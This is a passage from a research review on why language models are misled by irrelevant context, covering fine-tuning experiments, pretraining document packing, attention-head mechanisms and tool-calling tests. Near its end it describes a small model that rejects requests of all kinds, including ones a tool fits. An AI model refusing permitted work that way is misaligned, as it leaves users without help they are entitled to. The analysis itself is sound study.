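Other results in the table are harder to explain. Training with light distractors shrank the gap to 2.5 points, but it also lowered accuracy on clean problems by almost 15 points. The argument about relevance doesn't account for this drop, which is especially odd because hard distractors didn't cause one. In the light setting, problems of 11 or more steps contained no distractors, so the model was trained on plenty of long clean problems and still did worse on them than the clean-trained model. Chance differences between training runs may be responsible,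 but Yang and colleagues give only one figure for each kind of training, without the spread across repeated runs.

The same oddity appears on longer problems, where the clean-trained model scored 13.19 with distractors, against 6.90 and 7.23 for the light and medium models. This lead reflects greater skill at long calculations rather than greater robustness, because the clean-trained model was also far ahead on long problems without distractors. Long problems also leave little room for distractors, because the program limits the size of the graph. A third of the long problems in the distractor test came from the light setting, which added no distractors at up to 21 steps. The advantage of training with distractors mostly disappears at these lengths too. The mixed model beat the clean-trained one by 33.3 to 22.0 at 16 steps, but the two were level at 17 steps.

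The experiment is limited in two other ways. Each model trained on its 30,000 problems fifty times, far more repetition than is usual in fine-tuning, so it may have learned the habits of the training set unusually firmly. The distractors in the test also came from the same templates as those in training, so the models trained with distractors may have learned to recognise ones from these templates rather than irrelevance in general.

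The most important limit is that the results include no score for the original Llama model before its training, so it is unclear whether clean training made the model more distractible or left an existing weakness unchanged. Developers could respond to either finding by adding distractors, but only the first would justify saying that clean training *makes* models distractible.

### Searching for a better path

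Even the model trained on hard distractors solved fewer than one in five of the longer problems. To improve on this without changing the model, Yang and colleagues added a search. In each round, the model proposes several next steps, a second model scores them, and the search keeps only the best, which in the illustrated version means two of every four.

The second model is a process reward model, which judges partial solutions instead of final answers. It learned from solutions to about 6,000 problems. A program found the first wrong step in each solution and labelled that step and everything after it as bad. Defining an irrelevant quantity counted as a wrong step, as did getting a sum wrong.

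With the search, the hard-trained model's score on long problems with distractors rose from 18.57 to 24.17, and the medium-trained model's rose from 7.23 to 13.52. The clean-trained model gained much less where it most needed help, rising from 35.91 to 36.38 on problems of familiar length with distractors. A search can only choose among the steps a model proposes, so it helps little when the model rarely proposes the right ones. The search also makes the model generate several candidates at every step, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

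### Were the models distractible already?

Other research helps supply the missing baseline. A base model has been through pretraining but not instruction tuning, the supervised fine-tuning that teaches a model to answer requests. If clean fine-tuning were the only cause of distraction, base models should show little distraction.

Models are already prone to act on irrelevant context before instruction tuning. Kukreja and colleagues tested four base models on HotpotQA, where each question requires combining two passages. They kept both passages in the context and added unrelated paragraphs from Wikipedia. Two extra paragraphs made no difference to Llama-3.1-8B, but eight cut its accuracy from 68% to 18%. Mistral-7B fell from 72% to 24%. On GSM-IC, one irrelevant sentence cut the Llama model's accuracy from 64% to 47%. Kukreja and colleagues also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions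 of Llama-3.1-8B and found that much the same internal components, which they call intrusion heads, were involved in both. They didn't study how those components arose in training.

A defender could reply that pretraining teaches the presumption too. Web pages are untidy, but the sentences in an article are mostly about the same thing, and the earlier ones nearly always help predict what comes next. On this view, the presumption comes from how people write, and clean fine-tuning reinforces it. That is plausible, but it differs from the claim that curated datasets are the cause. If it is right, the problem would be harder to fix by changing a few thousand fine-tuning examples.

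Another question is whether exposure to irrelevant material would teach a model to ignore it. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) note that filters can't remove all the noise from pretraining data without also losing rare but useful documents. They pretrained small models on text in which they had replaced some sequences with random tokens. They suspected that ordinary models learn to use earlier noise to predict later noise, and found that models given a short warm-up on synthetic sequences gradually came to do this less. For a 1-billion-parameter model, a warm-up of just 65 million tokens reduced the natural text needed to reach the same result by up to 49%.

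So noise in the training data doesn't automatically teach a model to disregard noise. But Guo and colleagues measured how well their models predicted clean text, not how they handled distractors. Also, a sequence of only random tokens contains no relevant text, so it does little to teach a model to tell relevant text from noise.

### Unrelated documents packed together

Pretraining does regularly put irrelevant text before useful text in one situation. Models train on sequences of fixed length, and most documents are shorter, so developers pack several into one sequence with a marker between them. In the standard setup, a model predicting the next word of a news story can draw on everything earlier in the sequence, including an unrelated recipe or piece of computer code. If exposure to irrelevant text teaches models to ignore it, packing should be excellent practice.

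In *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested whether clean training is the cause. They pretrained four models of 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on the same 150 billion tokens, changing only how the documents were combined. The first was trained on random documents packed together, the second on documents packed with others from the same source, such as Wikipedia or GitHub, and the third on related documents matched by a keyword search. The fourth was also trained on packed documents, but masking stopped it from drawing on any document except the current one.

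The model trained on random combinations of documents did worst. With sequences of about 8,000 tokens, it averaged 29.6 on six tests of reading comprehension and answering from retrieved passages, compared with 33.2 for the model with masking and 32.7 for the one trained on related documents. (Zhao and colleagues report 34.54 for the related-document model, but the six scores they list average 32.7.) In another test, each question came with 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer. The masked and related-document models tended to be more accurate than the other two when that document was at the beginning or in the middle.

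This result counts against the simple claim that clean training makes models distractible. The model with masking had the cleanest possible pretraining in this respect, because unrelated documents could never influence it. Yet it handled irrelevant documents better than the model that was regularly exposed to them during pretraining. In GSM-DC, by contrast, the model with the cleanest training was the most distractible.

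One possible explanation is that the masked model was better overall, since it also predicted ordinary text more accurately and answered more questions with no passages supplied. Zhao and colleagues did not run the 30-document test with only the right document present, so they could not calculate a robustness gap. Another is that the two kinds of training give the model different feedback. GSM-DC's training solutions show the model exactly which facts to use and which to leave out. In a random pack, the only feedback is slightly better or worse prediction of the next word, and a marker separates the irrelevant text from the rest. A stray passage in a user's prompt has no such marker.

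Zhao and colleagues also measured the models' attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, giving each a share. When the models trained without masking read two unrelated 256-token documents in a row, they still gave 45–52% of their attention to the first document by the end of the second. An even split would be 50%, so on this measure they barely distinguished between the two. However, tokens can receive attention without having much effect on the output, so these models may have used little of the first document's content.

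*Focused Transformer* (2023) had reported much the same pattern, with the current document receiving about 1/d of the attention when d documents were in context. But it argued for the opposite response, which was to deliberately show the model unrelated documents alongside the right one during training, because standard training gives it no incentive to tell documents apart. This mostly fixed the attention problem. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their results differ from earlier suggestions that distraction during pretraining helps. The two findings may be compatible, because a method designed to contrast relevant and irrelevant text can teach a model something that accidental packing does not.

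Other evidence on packing mildly supports Zhao and colleagues. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (2024) found that masking raised reading comprehension from 46.7% to 47.9% and a measure of following the context from 40.6% to 42.4%, but slightly worsened summaries. *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026), on health records, cites a separate study in which grouping related documents also beat random packing. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) is more favorable to attention across documents. It found that packed training needed more documents before the model stopped improving, and attributes this to the richer contexts that packing provides.

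Masking attention between documents seems to have become more common. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues wrote that open-source pretraining software rarely did it. The *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) called it typical, although the model's developers let attention cross between documents in different languages. Many newer models may therefore have seen even less unrelated text than their predecessors, which did them no harm if Zhao and colleagues are right.

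### Attention that never reaches zero

Perhaps the cause is not the data at all. In standard attention, a model gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. No token's share can be exactly zero, so a model can't completely shut out an irrelevant passage. Small shares also add up. Suppose that one relevant token outscores each of n irrelevant ones by the same margin g. The irrelevant tokens together then receive this share of the attention:

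n·e^(−g) ÷ (1 + n·e^(−g))

With a margin of 5, ten irrelevant tokens receive about 6% of the attention, but 10,000 receive more than 98%. This simplified case would help explain why models struggle with very long irrelevant contexts even when nothing in them looks relevant.

But training can change the margin, and if it rises to 15, the same 10,000 tokens receive only 0.3% of the attention. The design of attention therefore makes some distraction unavoidable in principle but doesn't determine how much. The GSM-DC models had identical designs, yet their robustness gaps ranged from 2.5 to 46 points, so the design of attention can't account for that difference.

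The method of training matters as well as the data. Yang and colleagues compared full training, which adjusts all of a model's weights, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small number of added ones. When both methods used the same clean problems, full training led to much higher accuracy in the presence of distractors. The fully trained model still lost 46 points, however, so their conclusion that full training makes a model robust even without distractors in the data is too strong. LoRA may also have taught the task less well in general, in which case full training's higher accuracy reflects greater skill at the task and not resistance to distraction. Adding distractors to the training data narrowed the difference between the two methods.

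### What instruction tuning does to reliance on context

If a model learns from clean examples that everything in the context matters, it should rely on the context more as instruction tuning continues. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2024) measured this reliance during training. Its tests gave models contexts that contradicted well-known facts, or instructions such as to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" with a phrase ending in "heavy", and counted how often the models followed them. For Llama 2 7B, the rate rose from 30% to 60% early in instruction tuning, as the argument predicts, but then fell to about 35% while scores on standard tests kept improving. The same rise and fall occurred with three instruction datasets and three families of models.

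Goyal and colleagues attribute the fall in reliance on context to training examples that the model can answer without it. Suppose one example says that Emmy loved playing the violin and asks what instrument Emmy played. The model can only get the answer from the context. If the example is about Einstein, the model may have already memorized the answer. Early in training, examples like Emmy's produce the largest errors, so they have the most influence and push the model towards using the context. Once the model answers those correctly, examples like Einstein's dominate, and the model can improve on them by relying more on its memory. Reliance on context still fell when Goyal and colleagues removed the examples that didn't involve a context at all.

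Both kinds of example count as clean training, since the violin sentence is relevant in each, but they train different habits. Clean data can therefore make a model rely more or less on its context, depending on how often the context contains information the model doesn't already have.

Another result that doesn't fit the simple explanation comes from *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024). Wang and colleagues hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in a long stretch of irrelevant text and asked models to retrieve it. Most instruction-tuned models did worse than their base versions, seemingly because of the chat template, the markers that show which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. The Llama 2 13B chat model's recall was 92.1% with the template and 95.8% without it. The models also paid less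 attention to the user's text with the template. The paper suggests that this is because few examples in the common open instruction datasets require the model to consult what the user supplied. Artificially increasing attention to the user's text partly restored the same model's recall, to 93.8%.

Instruction tuning can thus weaken a model's use of its context without making it better at picking out what matters. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models were much less likely than base models to accept a brief false statement, but that the difference nearly vanished when the falsehood came in a coherent passage. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment on six models in which, more than 60% of the time, putting a passage before a question made them disregard an answer they knew, whether or not the passage was relevant. A model that can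 name the director of *The Dark Knight*, for example, might fail to do so after a passage about medieval poetry. This strongly suggests that the models presume context is relevant, although the experiment doesn't show how they came to do so.

Most of these studies use false contexts, and a model that resists false information may still be distracted by irrelevant information. But they show that instruction data affect how much a model relies on its context, and that the direction of the effect isn't obvious in advance.

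### Is it reasonable to expect relevance?

People also presume that what they are told is relevant, and the philosopher Paul Grice argued that conversation depends on this. If a driver says they have run out of petrol and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner, the driver assumes that the garage sells petrol and is probably open, because otherwise the remark would be pointless. Similarly, a pupil who reads about a neighbour's shampoo in an exam question has good reason to wonder how it is relevant. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information made children, and even some adults, worse at solving problems.

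In the Bayesian example, a belief of 0.999 may be right when a person has chosen every sentence in the prompt. A model that readily ignored parts of its instructions would be a bad assistant. The belief is wrong when a search system or another program has filled the context, because nobody has checked that the contents are relevant. On this account, the model has learned a sensible rule but applies it where it doesn't hold. Shi and colleagues also found that models did better when the prompt said they could ignore irrelevant information. This fits the account, because that sentence cancels the usual expectation that everything in the prompt is relevant.

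This defence explains why a model would try to use the sentence about shampoo, but not why it would then fail to account for a bar of soap lasting two months. The answer of $96 is wrong on any reading of the question. A sensible reader who couldn't see why the shampoo was mentioned would ignore it or ask about it. Expecting every sentence to be relevant suits a conversation, but it is still a fault in a product sold for reading search results.

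### From a small model to the largest ones

For a billion-parameter model solving artificial maths problems, the choice between clean and distractor-filled training data made a very large difference to how easily the model was distracted. This causal result shows that training data can control distractibility, but it doesn't establish that clean data explain the distraction seen in much larger models. Those models have had far more varied training, and the base models' results suggest that some of the weakness was there before any curated fine-tuning began.

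To determine whether clean training is the cause in a frontier model, researchers would need to run the same kind of comparison and also test its base model. Developers don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can't run this comparison or check how clean the data were. Some of those datasets may already contain distractors. For now, the most defensible claim is that clean training doesn't remove a tendency that models largely acquire in pretraining, and that in at least one small model it left that tendency much stronger than it had to be.

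## What happens inside a model when irrelevant text enters the prompt?

Researchers have also looked for the parts of a model that let irrelevant text affect its answers. If only a few parts are responsible, switching them off might be easier than retraining the model.

### From text to answer

A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token it reads, known as the residual stream, and each of its layers adds to these lists. Attention heads carry information between tokens. A head gives each earlier token a share of its attention, then adds a mixture of their information, weighted by those shares, to the current token's list. Other components, called MLPs, add information to each list separately, such as facts associated with "Germany". From the list at the last token, the model calculates a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities:

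probability of a token = e^(its logit) ÷ sum of e^(logit) over all tokens

Adding 1 to a token's logit therefore multiplies its odds by e, or about 2.7, if the other logits stay the same.

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja and colleagues show how the logit of "Berlin" changes when different text comes before "The capital of Germany is". The last column below gives each change's effect on the odds, assuming no other logit changes.

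| Text placed first | Kind | Change in logit | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | Golden | +4.8 | 122 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | Related | +1.8 | 6 |
| "Calculator." | Random | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| "Computers are useful." | Irrelevant | −1.1 | 0.3 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | Irrelevant | −2.3 | 0.1 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | Counterfactual | −2.6 | 0.07 |

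In this example, the longer sentence about computers does nearly as much harm as the false claim about Munich. Averaged over many facts, a short irrelevant sentence lowered the right answer's logit by 0.4 to 1.5 in four of the five models and raised it by 0.5 in the fifth, Qwen2.5-7B.

Irrelevant text can make "Berlin" less likely by raising the logits of other words or by lowering the logit of "Berlin" itself.

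### Words in the prompt become more likely

Niu and colleagues studied the first of these effects, which they named contextual entrainment. A model assigns a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even if it is unrelated to the question. For example, putting "Bananas are yellow" before "Greece is located in" raises the probability that the model will continue with "yellow". Putting a single random word there instead, such as "Promotion", makes that word more likely too. The effect occurred in all five models they tested, GPT-2 XL and four Llama models.

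The distracting words typically started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and putting them in the prompt could multiply that probability by 10 to 100. Even a hundredfold increase raises it only to between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, so entrainment will rarely make a random word the model's answer. Entrainment matters more when the word was already a plausible answer.

False statements had a larger effect than true ones. In the question about Greece, "Japan is in Africa" raised the logit of "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" raised the logit of "Asia". Unlike the claim about Munich, this false statement doesn't contradict the right answer to the question.

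Entrainment resembles an effect found earlier in induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, these heads make B more likely. Entrainment makes B more likely even if A doesn't appear again.

Whole sentences also become more likely when they appear in the prompt, as Liu and Chu found in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 26 models from seven families. When a sentence stating an opinion appeared in the prompt, the probability of each of its tokens rose on average about 50-fold in the smallest Qwen3 model and about 28-fold in the 32-billion-parameter version. But larger models also showed a bigger increase in the probability of other sentences on similar subjects, so they may copy less while still being influenced by the context in broader ways.

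Liu and Chu then measured the effect on answers by putting a true statement about something else before each question, such as "Paris is part of France" before asking which country Tokyo is in. Accuracy fell from 79.4% to 44.7% for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 79.2% to 73.0% for the instruction-tuned version. For the base version of Gemma-2-9B, it fell from 57.0% to 7.6%, a drop so steep that the model may often have been continuing a pattern instead of answering the question. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma lost 6.6 points.

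Instruction tuning was therefore associated with much less distraction on this test. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning on clean examples always makes models more distractible, although outsiders don't know how clean these models' training data were.

### Switching off the heads that copy

To find the heads behind entrainment, Niu and colleagues attached an on-off switch to each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. They left the model itself unchanged and trained only the switches, to minimise:

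logit of the distracting word − logit of the right answer + a penalty for each head switched off

This method picked out 36 attention heads for questions about capital cities. In one example, the prompt falsely said that Germany's capital is Moscow and then asked for the capital of Nigeria. "Berlin" and "Moscow" ranked second and fourth among the model's possible next tokens. With the heads switched off, they fell to 53rd and 68th. Across all the capital-city test questions, the distracting word's average rank fell from about 38th to 1,290th, close to its rank of 1,757th with no distracting text. Switching off the heads lowered scores on tasks such as translation and spelling correction by at most about 3 points.

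In these capital-city tests, entrainment made the wrong answers more likely, but the right answer still ranked first on average, with or without the distracting text and with the heads on or off.

The search also found a different set of heads for each type of question, ranging from 30 heads for questions about a country's language to 110 for questions about which company makes a product. Niu and colleagues concluded that the heads are specific to the task, but later work suggests that many are shared. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) searched for heads on 19 types of relation separately and then on a mixture of them. Switching off the 80 heads found using the mixture worked at least as well, on average, as switching off 80 chosen for the relation being tested.

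The distracting text reduced the right answer's lead over the distracting word. They measured what share of that lost lead each intervention restored, with 1 meaning full recovery. Intervening on the shared heads scored 1.46 and on the specialised heads 1.40, so both left the right answer further ahead than it had been before the distracting text was added.

Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) showed in *EXCISE* why overshooting matters. They added irrelevant sentences to multiple-choice medical questions. For example, a question with "teardrop cells" as a wrong option gained a sentence about an aunt whose parrot has teardrop-shaped feathers. Switching off the attention heads that earlier work had linked to distraction raised the average accuracy of four models from 40.8% to 58.8%. But when the added sentence pointed to the right option, switching off the same heads cut accuracy from 78.5% to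 32.9%.

These models were avoiding whatever the sentence mentioned, since a model that ignored it would score the same in both cases. When Hong and colleagues blocked every attention head from using the added sentence, the models scored 64.4% and 65.0%, close to their accuracy without it. This worked because the researchers already knew which sentence to block.

Liu and Chu's results also suggest that copying is only part of the problem. In their head-masking experiment, adding a true statement about another subject to the prompt lowered average accuracy from 77.5% to 60.7%. Switching off a small set of heads shared across question types roughly halved entrainment but brought accuracy back to only 64.5%. Switching off heads chosen for each question type removed nearly all the entrainment, but accuracy rose only to 62.1%, partly because it did more damage to the model's other abilities.

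### Why "Berlin" loses support

Adding "Computers are useful" to the prompt makes "Computers" more likely and also lowers the logit of "Berlin", which the first effect alone would not do. *The Intrusion Pathway* investigates why that logit falls, using five base models: GPT-2 XL and four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

The irrelevant sentence doesn't appear to interfere with the model's information about Germany. The MLPs add related facts at the word "Germany", and Kukreja and colleagues found that an irrelevant sentence left the signal they measured there effectively unchanged. The MLPs also add associated information at "Computers".

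Some heads then copy words from the irrelevant sentence into the list at the last token, which the model uses to predict the answer. To test this, the researchers replaced the information at one word's position with that of a different word, while keeping the attention shares fixed. The heads' output shifted towards the new word. Some heads copied a mixture of several words, but the mixture matched only a small part of what they added.

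Some attention heads in the middle layers normally pick out an answer stated in the context. They gave unrelated text only about 1% of their attention, compared with 19–27% for a correct answer stated in the expected form.

Even so, the output of the middle layers had changed. When the researchers replaced the attention heads' output there with output from a run without the irrelevant text, the right answer's logit recovered 41–90% of what it had lost in four of the models. The replacement didn't reliably help Qwen with long irrelevant passages. In all five models, it also removed between a third and nearly nine-tenths of the benefit of a sentence that stated the answer, so it wouldn't work as a general fix. Stopping these heads from attending to the irrelevant text raised the right answer's logit by at most 0.17, so much of the damage must reach them indirectly, through changes that earlier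 parts of the model have made.

### Intrusion heads

To find more specific culprits, Kukreja and colleagues gave every head an intrusion score. For each example, they multiplied the head's attention to the irrelevant text by the fall in its direct contribution to the right answer's logit, then averaged over all N examples:

s(h) = (1/N) × Σ a × max(0, c_clean − c_irrelevant)

Here a is the share of head h's attention from the last token that goes to the irrelevant text, and c is the head's contribution to the right answer's logit in each run. If a head gives 30% of its attention to the sentence about computers and its contribution to "Berlin" falls from 0.8 to 0.3, it scores 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 on that example. If its contribution stays the same or rises, it scores zero, however much attention it gives the sentence.

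The heads with the highest scores are the intrusion heads. Each one's output has two parts, P from the irrelevant text and U from everything else. P mostly made words like "Computers" more likely and had almost no direct effect on "Berlin". The loss of support for "Berlin" came from U, because the heads contributed less from the question itself.

Attention shares always add up to 1, so any attention the irrelevant text gains must be lost elsewhere. In Llama and Mistral, nearly all of it came from the start-of-text marker rather than from the question. The largest loss of support in both models was in what the heads drew from the last token's own list, which suggests that the list's contents had already changed.

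The evidence for this explanation is much stronger in GPT-2 XL than in Llama. In GPT-2 XL, the combined direct contribution of twenty selected intrusion heads to the right answer's logit fell by 2.95 when a short irrelevant sentence came first. In Llama, that contribution fell by just 0.06, while the right answer's total logit fell by 1.45. Most of the loss in Llama must have come from other components or the heads' indirect effects.

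It is also unclear how much the loss depends on what the irrelevant text says. When the researchers compared it with neutral filler of the same length, the irrelevant text still gave distracting words an extra boost, but much of the difference in support for the right answer disappeared. Much of the loss may therefore come from having any text in front of the question. The effect on the right answer levelled off at about 50 tokens, so it doesn't explain why much longer contexts can be worse.

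Intrusion heads appear to be different from the heads behind entrainment. In Llama, none of the top twenty intrusion heads are among the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues identified for capital cities. That alone is weak evidence, because two random sets of these sizes would share no heads about half the time. The heads' positions are stronger evidence, since 17 of the twenty intrusion heads are in the last third of the model, compared with 3 of the 36 entrainment heads.

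### Masking ten heads

Kukreja and colleagues next stopped about ten intrusion heads, roughly 1% of each model's total, from drawing on the context when producing an answer. They chose heads that were not also important for finding useful information. The blocked attention goes to the remaining tokens, so the mask changes a head's output by:

−P + (a ÷ (1 − a)) × U

If an attention head gives 20% of its attention to the irrelevant text, masking that text removes its contribution to the head's output and increases the weight on each remaining token by a quarter.

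The researchers chose the heads using simple factual questions, then tested the same mask on four tasks: GSM-DC, GSM-IC, HotpotQA and PubMedQA, which asks questions about medical abstracts. Distractors lowered accuracy, and the table shows how much of that loss each method recovered.

| Task | Mask on ten heads | Mask on twenty heads | Clean state restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
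| GSM-IC | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |
| Average | 56.9% | 30.5% | 97.6% |

On GSM-IC, for instance, masking ten attention heads raised Llama's accuracy from 47% to 59%, compared with 64% on clean problems. Masking twenty heads helped less, probably because the larger set included heads that also help the model use relevant information.

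The results behind the average are uneven. With two irrelevant abstracts added to PubMedQA questions, the mask made no difference in three of the four models. With four irrelevant paragraphs added to HotpotQA questions, Llama's accuracy was 44% with or without the mask, but with six, the mask raised it from 22% to 56%. It is hard to see why the masked model would do better with more irrelevant text, so chance may explain some of this. When comparing all the methods on the same set of conditions, the paper's appendix also gives a lower recovery figure for PubMedQA, 45.3%, which would reduce the overall average from 57% to about 52%.

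The mask's small effect on the kind of question used to find the heads is more puzzling. In Llama, masking ten heads raised the right answer's logit by about 0.01 on factual questions with irrelevant text, less than 1% of the drop that text had caused. The mask may help on longer tasks for reasons that the experiments on factual questions don't capture.

The mask did little harm when the context contained only useful evidence. But when useful and irrelevant sentences appeared together, masking the whole context made the right answer less likely in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. To avoid this, someone would need to tell the system which part was irrelevant, and identifying that part is usually the main difficulty.

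### Restoring the clean state

The last column of the table comes from a different experiment. At each step of an answer, the researchers replaced the entire list of numbers at the last token with the list from a run without the distractors. This recovered 97.6% of the lost accuracy on average. They call the method an oracle because it needs a clean version of the prompt, and anyone who has that can use the model's answer to it instead.

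The result is also limited evidence about where the damage happens, because in Llama the replacement came just before the last two of 32 layers. By then the list contains most of what the model needs to choose the next token, so putting in the clean version supplies a nearly finished clean answer.

Patched models sometimes beat their clean scores, so patching does more than copy the clean answer. In a version of GSM-IC that checks only the first token of the answer, Llama-3.1-70B scored 57.8% without distractors, 40.8% with them and 65.6% after patching. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that the final layers may combine the restored list with useful information elsewhere in the prompt.

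### Attention and uncertainty when models get it wrong

Lee and colleagues measured one model's attention to the mathematical distractors in Gema and colleagues' counting questions. The model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, attended much more to the distractors when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly.

This is only a correlation, because the team didn't change the attention to see whether the answers improved. A model that is already going wrong may attend to the distractors more often, so the error may cause the attention. A model can also attend to a sentence to reject it, as Lee and colleagues point out.

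Other experiments show that a model can attend to the right item and still answer wrongly. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) tested models on remembering letters. When a model missed a match, its most important heads were usually attending to the correct item, but information from other items interfered with the result. Sharpening the model's attention barely helped, while removing the distracting information helped more. But when a model wrongly reported a match with a similar item, its attention was nearly always in the wrong place.

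Lee and colleagues also measured uncertainty as they increased the number of hard negatives from zero to ten. They used entropy, which is low when a model gives nearly all the probability to one token and high when it spreads the probability over many:

entropy = −Σ p × log p

Entropy rose steadily with the number of distractors. However, the entropy score used the ten most uncertain tokens in each response, and a longer response has more chances to contain very uncertain tokens. Hard negatives can make models reason for longer, so some of the increase may come from length rather than lower confidence.

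For each sentence in a medical case, Hong and colleagues compared the model's internal representation of that sentence with its representation of the rest of the case. When adding a distractor changed the model's answer from right to wrong, the distractor was the sentence that fit the rest worst 78–93% of the time. In one written explanation, the model described the distracting detail about a parrot as a red herring and then used it as a clue.

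The distractors were jokes or remarks about other people, so they may be easier to pick out than a hard negative about the same patient. Still, the models used the distractors even though the models' internal states contained information that could have identified them. This is consistent with a model having learned to presume relevance so strongly that good evidence of irrelevance doesn't overcome that presumption.

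### Where the heads come from

None of these experiments shows which stage of training produced the heads. Some evidence suggests that the tendency to copy comes from pretraining. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention research, describes the finding that induction heads appear at the same point in training as a sharp improvement in learning from examples in the prompt. A model may therefore acquire some copying mechanisms because copying is useful. But entrainment doesn't require the repeated cue that defines induction, and no one has traced the heads behind entrainment or intrusion back to that point in training.

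The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B share 13 of their top 20 later-layer intrusion heads, which also suggests that much of the mechanism forms before instruction tuning.

The evidence about individual heads also comes from small models. Kukreja and colleagues tested their mask on models of up to about 8 billion parameters, nearly all of them base models, and the other experiments that switched off heads used models of up to 14 billion. Much larger models may rely on different heads or use more heads for the same function.

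Researchers could test the role of clean data by comparing the original model's intrusion scores with those of the models trained on GSM-DC problems with and without distractors. This would show whether clean training strengthens these heads, training with distractors weakens them, or the difference in behaviour comes from somewhere else.

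## Why do models call tools that do not fit the request?

A tool can be a distractor too. Developers often give a model one fixed list of tools, and the model has to recognise when a request needs none of them.

*Hammer* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) explains the task with a simple example. The user asks "What is 1 + 2?" and the model is given a list of functions, each with a name, a description and parameters. If the list contains an addition function, add(a, b), the model should output add(a=1, b=2). The output should be the same if the list also contains mult(a, b), which multiplies. If the list contains only mult, the model should make no call.

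The standard test of this skill is the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). When a request needs a call, BFCL compares the model's call with a reference answer. To measure irrelevance detection, it gives the model only functions that don't fit the request and checks that the model calls none of them. Its developers wrote 240 of these prompts, and users supplied another 884.

BFCL's irrelevance detection test is easy to pass, because any answer without a readable call counts, even a wrong one. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, found that Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, scored 100% on irrelevance detection and 0% on everything that needed a call. It mostly wrote prose, often with the call inside a block of Python code, which BFCL's software doesn't recognise. When Kovalenko and Redchych accepted calls in other formats, the model's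 irrelevance detection fell to 87.5%. A model can also raise this score by calling tools less often, so the score means little without the model's accuracy on requests that need a call.

### How often it happens

The mistakes tend to look sensible, like the call to lawsuit_search for a question about Texas traffic laws. Kovalenko and Redchych found a model that used an internal rate of return tool when asked for an external rate of return, and a mortgage calculator when asked about compound interest. It also entered "Lion" as the identifier of a genetic variant when asked about a lion's dominant genetic trait.

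Zeng, You and colleagues reported in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (April 2026) that top-tier models averaged 80.2% on irrelevance detection and open models 62.5%. This means that when no tool fitted, the top-tier models still called one about a fifth of the time, and the open models more than a third. The top-tier models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

More capable models don't always do better. In *Exploring Weaknesses in Function Call Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Bo and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-0.6B scored 90.4% on requests that no tool fit, while the 4-billion-parameter version scored 62.2% and the 8-billion-parameter version 71.4%. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the small model's tendency to reject requests of all kinds. The small model also made no call in a third of the cases where a tool did fit.

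### Does training on tool calls cause it?

Lin and colleagues noticed the problem while fine-tuning small models on 60,000 public examples made with APIGen. As the models got better at choosing functions, they got worse at recognising when no function fitted the request. The examples may have taught the models to presume that the tools they are given are relevant.

To fix this, Lin and colleagues deleted the correct function from the list in 7,500 of the examples and changed the expected output to an empty list. APIGen's designers had made some of their own 8,000 examples the same way. To find the right share of such examples, Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B several times on 10,000 examples, varying the share that had no correct function. A larger share improved irrelevance detection but made the model worse at function calling, and about 10% gave the best overall score.

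The finished Hammer-7B scored 72.9% on irrelevance detection, below the 79.8% of xLAM-7B, another model trained on APIGen data. But when a tool did fit, Hammer-7B called it more often (92.7% against 80.5%). Better judgement would improve both scores, so the added examples may have changed how readily a model calls tools more than how well it judges whether they fit.

Training on tool calls doesn't always damage irrelevance detection. Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train four Qwen models on function-calling data from ByteDance, in two versions for each model. The models' irrelevance detection ranged from 55.6% to 90.4% before training and from 69.8% to 78.1% after two rounds. It fell a lot in the smallest model, barely changed in the largest and rose in the other two. The training seems to have replaced each model's original readiness to call tools with one set by the data.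 The dataset is private, but it apparently included some requests with no suitable tool.

*Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* reports the largest improvement. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B called a function on nearly every irrelevance prompt and scored 1.3%. After fine-tuning on any one of three synthetic datasets, each of which included requests that needed no call, it scored between 93% and 98%.

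Yet the same fine-tuned models were right only 28–69% of the time on no-call requests from the datasets they hadn't trained on. One of those datasets has vague questions, such as "What can you do?", and requests that leave out a necessary detail, such as a flight's destination. A model can evidently learn to decline one kind of request and still get another kind wrong.

### A model that learned to refuse

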